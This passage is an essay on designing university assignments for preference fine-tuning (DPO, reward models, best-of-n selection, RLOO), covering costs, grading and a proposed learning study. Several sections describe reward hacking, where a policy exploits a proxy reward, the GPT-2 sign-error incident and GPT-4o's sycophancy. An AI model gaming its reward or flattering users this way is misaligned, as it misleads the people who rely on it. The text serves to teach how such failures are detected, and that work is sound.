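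The two-stage pipeline doesn't automatically solve this problem. A student who runs PPO and logs only the proxy reward may see an even more misleading curve than a DPO student, because the reward appears to measure quality. To detect overoptimization with either method, the student has to judge responses from several checkpoints independently of the training metrics. This is easier with reinforcement learning because training already generates responses the student can read, while a DPO student has to decide to stop and sample them.

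Even with those samples, a DPO student can't reproduce Gao and colleagues' plot, in which a fixed proxy's score rises while the gold score falls. DPO's implicit reward changes with every update. The student can see that the answers have become longer or worse, but has no fixed score whose errors the policy has learned to exploit.

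## Assignments that combine DPO with the missing parts

The default final project in CSE 5525, Ohio State's introductory course in language processing, requires DPO and offers the missing parts as options. In the spring 2026 version, students fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about 1 billion parameters, on instructions, then train it with DPO on a public preference dataset. They compare the model before and after DPO on instruction following, safety, grade-school math and short programs. Their report must explain how DPO changed the model's behavior and what new failures it introduced.

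A correct and well-analyzed baseline earns about 70% of the project grade. For the rest, teams choose one or two extensions from a long list or propose their own. The starter code includes a script for training a reward model, but only teams that choose the PPO option need it.

With this design, every student generates text with the model before and after DPO, so nobody can finish with only a falling loss curve as evidence. If DPO makes the model comply with harmful requests or forget arithmetic, the evaluations should reveal it.

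Whether students learn more than that depends on the extension. A team that compares DPO with PPO under the same compute budget will sample from the policy during training and may see it exploit a reward model. A team that measures response speed, or tries adapters of different sizes, can earn full marks without doing either. The grading does reduce the risk of choosing PPO, because it rewards sound analysis, including honest discussion of negative results, and doesn't require better performance.

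A practicum from Kazan Federal University makes DPO optional. In the version Arabov (2026) published in *Natural Language Processing*, students must audit a preference dataset for duplicates, malformed pairs and labels of unclear origin, and split it so that closely related pairs don't end up in both training and validation. Students with enough compute then run DPO or train a reward model, and the rest submit a training plan. Arabov warns that DPO's reward signal can't be audited independently of the policy, but only students who choose to train a reward model have a separate reward signal to audit.

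CSE 5525 has enough compute to require more. SkillsMP's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator*, a third-party copy of Thinking Machines' January 2026 prices, lists training for Llama-3.2-1B at $0.09 per million tokens. At that price, each student's $250 credit would have bought about 2.8 billion tokens.

The same project would now cost more. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Llama-3.2-1B as retired in June 2026. The cheapest base model (one without chat training) on the list costs $1.177 per million training tokens, so $250 buys about 210 million tokens, still enough for several runs on 10,000 preference pairs.

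### Four additions and their likely costs

The table gives estimated hours and compute costs of four additions for a student who already has working DPO code. The estimates assume prompts of 200 tokens, responses of 300 tokens, and the prices that Thinking Machines lists for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. These are $0.195 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million generated and $0.44 per million trained on. I apply the same rates to a reward model. On these assumptions, DPO on 10,000 pairs costs about $6. The hours are rough guesses, and the compute figures cover only runs that work the first time.

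| Addition | What students build | Estimated compute | Estimated hours | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log chosen and rejected probabilities and response length | Two curves, and samples from five checkpoints | Under $1 | 2 | A separate reward, new labels |
| Train a reward model and pick among samples | A scoring head, its loss, and best-of-n selection | $6 | 8 | A policy that learns from its own samples |
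| Run a second round of DPO | Sampling and labeling code, and a control run | $5, plus labels | 6 | Sampling throughout training |
| Train with RLOO | Generation during training, advantages, a KL penalty | $16, plus a reward model | 15 | A deliberate search for rare responses |

One successful run of everything, including the original DPO run, would cost about $35. Students will need several attempts, but even five times that amount is less than Ohio State's credit, so they are shorter on time than on money for compute.

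Logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities takes the least time because the loss function already computes them. Students only have to plot the two averages separately instead of the gap between them. Measuring response length requires generated text, so the training script should pause at five checkpoints and generate answers to the same 100 held-out prompts. An instructor could ask students to choose a checkpoint from the loss curve alone, then read the samples and decide whether they still want it. If the model's answers had doubled in length, students would learn that the loss curve didn't show it.

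With a separate reward model, students can look for reward hacking without training the policy again. They sample 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, save and score them, then pick the highest-scoring response from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment*, teaches best-of-n selection as a way to align a model without changing its weights. It also makes the KL divergence easy to bound, since picking the best of $n$ responses moves the distribution by at most

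$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 0.64 for 4 responses, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. The student can therefore plot reward against distance from the original model without estimating the distance.

The plot also needs an independent quality score. For 100 prompts, comparing each of the three picks with a random response to the same prompt takes 300 judgments, or five hours at a minute each, which a team of three can share. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the class may see only that quality stops improving while the reward keeps rising. Students with time left could fine-tune the model on the selected responses. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* calls this rejection sampling and presents it as an optimization step that reinforcement learning later replaces.

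A second round of DPO shows students what their own policy gets wrong. They sample two new responses to each of 3,000 prompts, label the pairs and run the same training script again. In a class of 30, each student would label 100 pairs, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at a minute per pair. Labeling the pairs with a reward model trained on the original data would be faster but would add no new human judgments.

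The choice of reference model can make the second round look better than it is. Suppose a student uses the first-round policy $\pi_1$ as the new reference, and the new labels reflect the same reward as the old ones. If both rounds reach their optimum, the final policy is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the second round uses the first round's model as its reference, two rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.05. An improvement could then come from the weaker penalty rather than the new pairs. Keeping the original reference model in both rounds avoids this problem. Students also need a control run that continues training on old pairs for the same number of updates, since extra training alone could change the result.

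### Making reinforcement learning small enough

RLOO lets students train a policy on its own responses throughout training, and it omits the parts of PPO that seem to cause the most confusion. *Q&A 1* (Lambert, 2026) answers questions from people taking Lambert's online course, and the PPO questions are about generalized advantage estimation, the shape of the probability ratio and the clipping of the policy and value losses. A simple RLOO exercise that makes one update per batch needs none of these. The questions are only anecdotal evidence, and Lambert collected them before the course reached DPO, so they can't show whether students find DPO easier.

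*Homework 2*, which trains GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as the reward, could become an RLOO exercise with few changes. Students already have two weeks, starter code and a free GPU, and the model writes at most 48 new tokens per review. They fill in the reward, the log-probability and the loss. The handout's update multiplies each response's gradient by its reward, a probability between 0 and 1, so it makes every response more likely, even a negative review. If two responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, RLOO instead gives them advantages of +0.2 and -0.2, so the update makes the second less likely.

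The handout's update rule has no KL penalty. An instructor could have students train without one first, see the reviews deteriorate, and then add a KL penalty against a reference model. The starter code already prints the current text every ten steps, so students could read the reviews as they get worse.

Because *Homework 2* is small in scale, a correct program may produce a reward curve that barely rises. The assignment uses batches of four reviews, while the typical PPO settings in Lambert's lecture use 256 to 1,024 prompts. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a batch of four has about eight times the error of a batch of 256. Students should first test their code on a simple reward they can calculate themselves, such as the number of periods, as in ARENA's exercise. If that reward rises and the learned one doesn't, the problem probably isn't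 in the RLOO code.

### Matching the exercise to the course

A one-week homework in a language-processing course leaves time for DPO and the logs, and its students may not have studied reinforcement learning. Students in CSE 5525, The Ohio State University's *Foundations of Speech and Language Processing* (2026), are expected to know programming and probability and to be ready to pick up machine learning quickly, but the course page doesn't mention policy gradients.

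The staff could still add best-of-n selection by training one reward model for the whole class and distributing it with 64 saved, scored responses to each prompt. Students could then do that part without a GPU in perhaps two extra hours. They would see which responses the reward model scores highly and where they disagree with its scores, though they wouldn't learn how to train one. For a language course, this is probably the best use of the time.

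In a reinforcement learning course, sampling from the current policy should be the main task, with DPO as the offline comparison, since students have already learned the theory behind such sampling. Stanford's CS224R project has this structure, and CS234 gives students a true reward to compare with a learned one. To make the comparison fair, the same reward model should label the DPO pairs and score the RLOO responses, and both runs should use the same number of scored responses.

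An assignment in an AI safety course can make failure the main result. *Unit 2* of BlueDot Impact's AI safety course, which covers training, opens with the story of how GPT-2 became "maximally lewd" after a sign error at OpenAI led it to produce the text that human labelers rated lowest. DPO students can reproduce a version of this failure by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The original failure came from a bug, but a model can also exploit a reward when the code is correct.

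To show this, an instructor could plant a flaw in the preference data, such as labels that always favor the response that agrees with the user in a fifth of the pairs. Without being told about the flaw, students would train a reward model on the data, use it to select the best of 64 responses, and try to work out which trait it had learned to reward. They could then run DPO on the same pairs and check the policy's answers for the same bias. GPT-4o's sycophancy, which Wang's lecture mentions in a course on safety in generative AI, would make a good introduction.

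If the instructor plants a flaw in the labels, they know what students should find. But the exercise could also lead students to think that reward hacking happens only when someone has corrupted the labels. A second run on the uncorrected dataset, whose labels already favor longer answers, would help prevent that.

### The case for a smaller exercise

Every addition makes it more likely that some students won't finish. A student who spends two weeks on generation code and never gets RLOO to learn hasn't seen a policy exploit its reward. That student has probably learned less about preference learning than one who spent the same two weeks completing DPO, trying three values of beta, reading 200 responses and writing a careful explanation of what changed. CSE 5525's grading reflects this view by giving most of the credit to a sound baseline.

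This is a strong argument against requiring the whole pipeline at once, but a weaker one against additions that each produce a result on their own. A student who completes DPO and the logs but not the reward model still has a finished exercise. Staff can also hand out a trained model at the start of each stage, as in the Taiwanese homework on cilantro, so that an error in one stage doesn't block the next.

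Some struggle may be useful too. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Anthropic researchers in which developers learned Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, with or without an AI assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that 52 mostly junior engineers completed two coding tasks and a quiz, and that the AI group scored 17% lower. The time that group saved was not statistically significant. According to The Decoder, the group without AI encountered more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them understand the concepts.

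The trial suggests that an exercise can lose much of its value if a coding assistant does the debugging. It doesn't show that harder exercises teach more, because everyone had the same tasks. InfoQ also reports that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who delegated the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions.

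### Measuring what students learn

A limited search of preprints found no study that compares what students learn from DPO with what they learn from the two-stage pipeline, though education journals may contain one. The closest match, *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (2024), describes a course with more than 1,000 students and a homework that used DPO to train a model to favor live-action adaptations of manga. It surveyed students on whether they accepted a language model as a grader, not on what they learned about DPO. *Teaching LLMs at Charles University* (2024) presents classroom activities and assignments from a course with 51 students. The assignments use language models for tasks such as translation and weather reports.

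A course could run the comparison itself. After a short test of prior knowledge, the staff would randomly assign half the students to DPO with logs and the other half to a reward model followed by RLOO. Both groups would start from the same model and preference pairs, follow the same rules on AI assistance, and stop after 12 hours of work, finished or not. The analysis would include every student in their assigned group, because leaving out those who didn't finish would hide the main disadvantage of the longer exercise.

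About four weeks later, students would diagnose training failures they hadn't seen before, without AI assistance. For each one, they would receive the settings, the training curves and ten sampled responses, then name a likely cause and describe a run that could confirm it. Graders wouldn't know which exercise a student had done.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) supplies a realistic test item. The paper describes using DPO to train a model to give feedback on essays. With a learning rate of 1e-6, a beta of 0.2 and two epochs, training was unstable and the model produced malformed text. A later run used a learning rate of 5e-7 and one epoch. Because at least two settings changed, the fix doesn't show which one caused the problem. A good answer would propose changing one setting at a time. It might also point out that people wrote the chosen responses and a model wrote the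 rejected ones, so the policy could have learned to tell them apart by superficial features of style.

That item favors the DPO group, just as a bug in the KL penalty would favor the RLOO group. The main score should therefore come from items on a method neither group has used, such as repeated fine-tuning on the responses a reward model scores highest. If the answers grow longer each round while the reward rises, a student has to recognize that the reward may no longer track quality.

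With 51 students, such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for one homework assignment. With 1,000 students, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18. Smaller courses would have to pool their results over several years or universities to detect a difference that small. After the test, the groups could swap exercises so that nobody misses part of the material.
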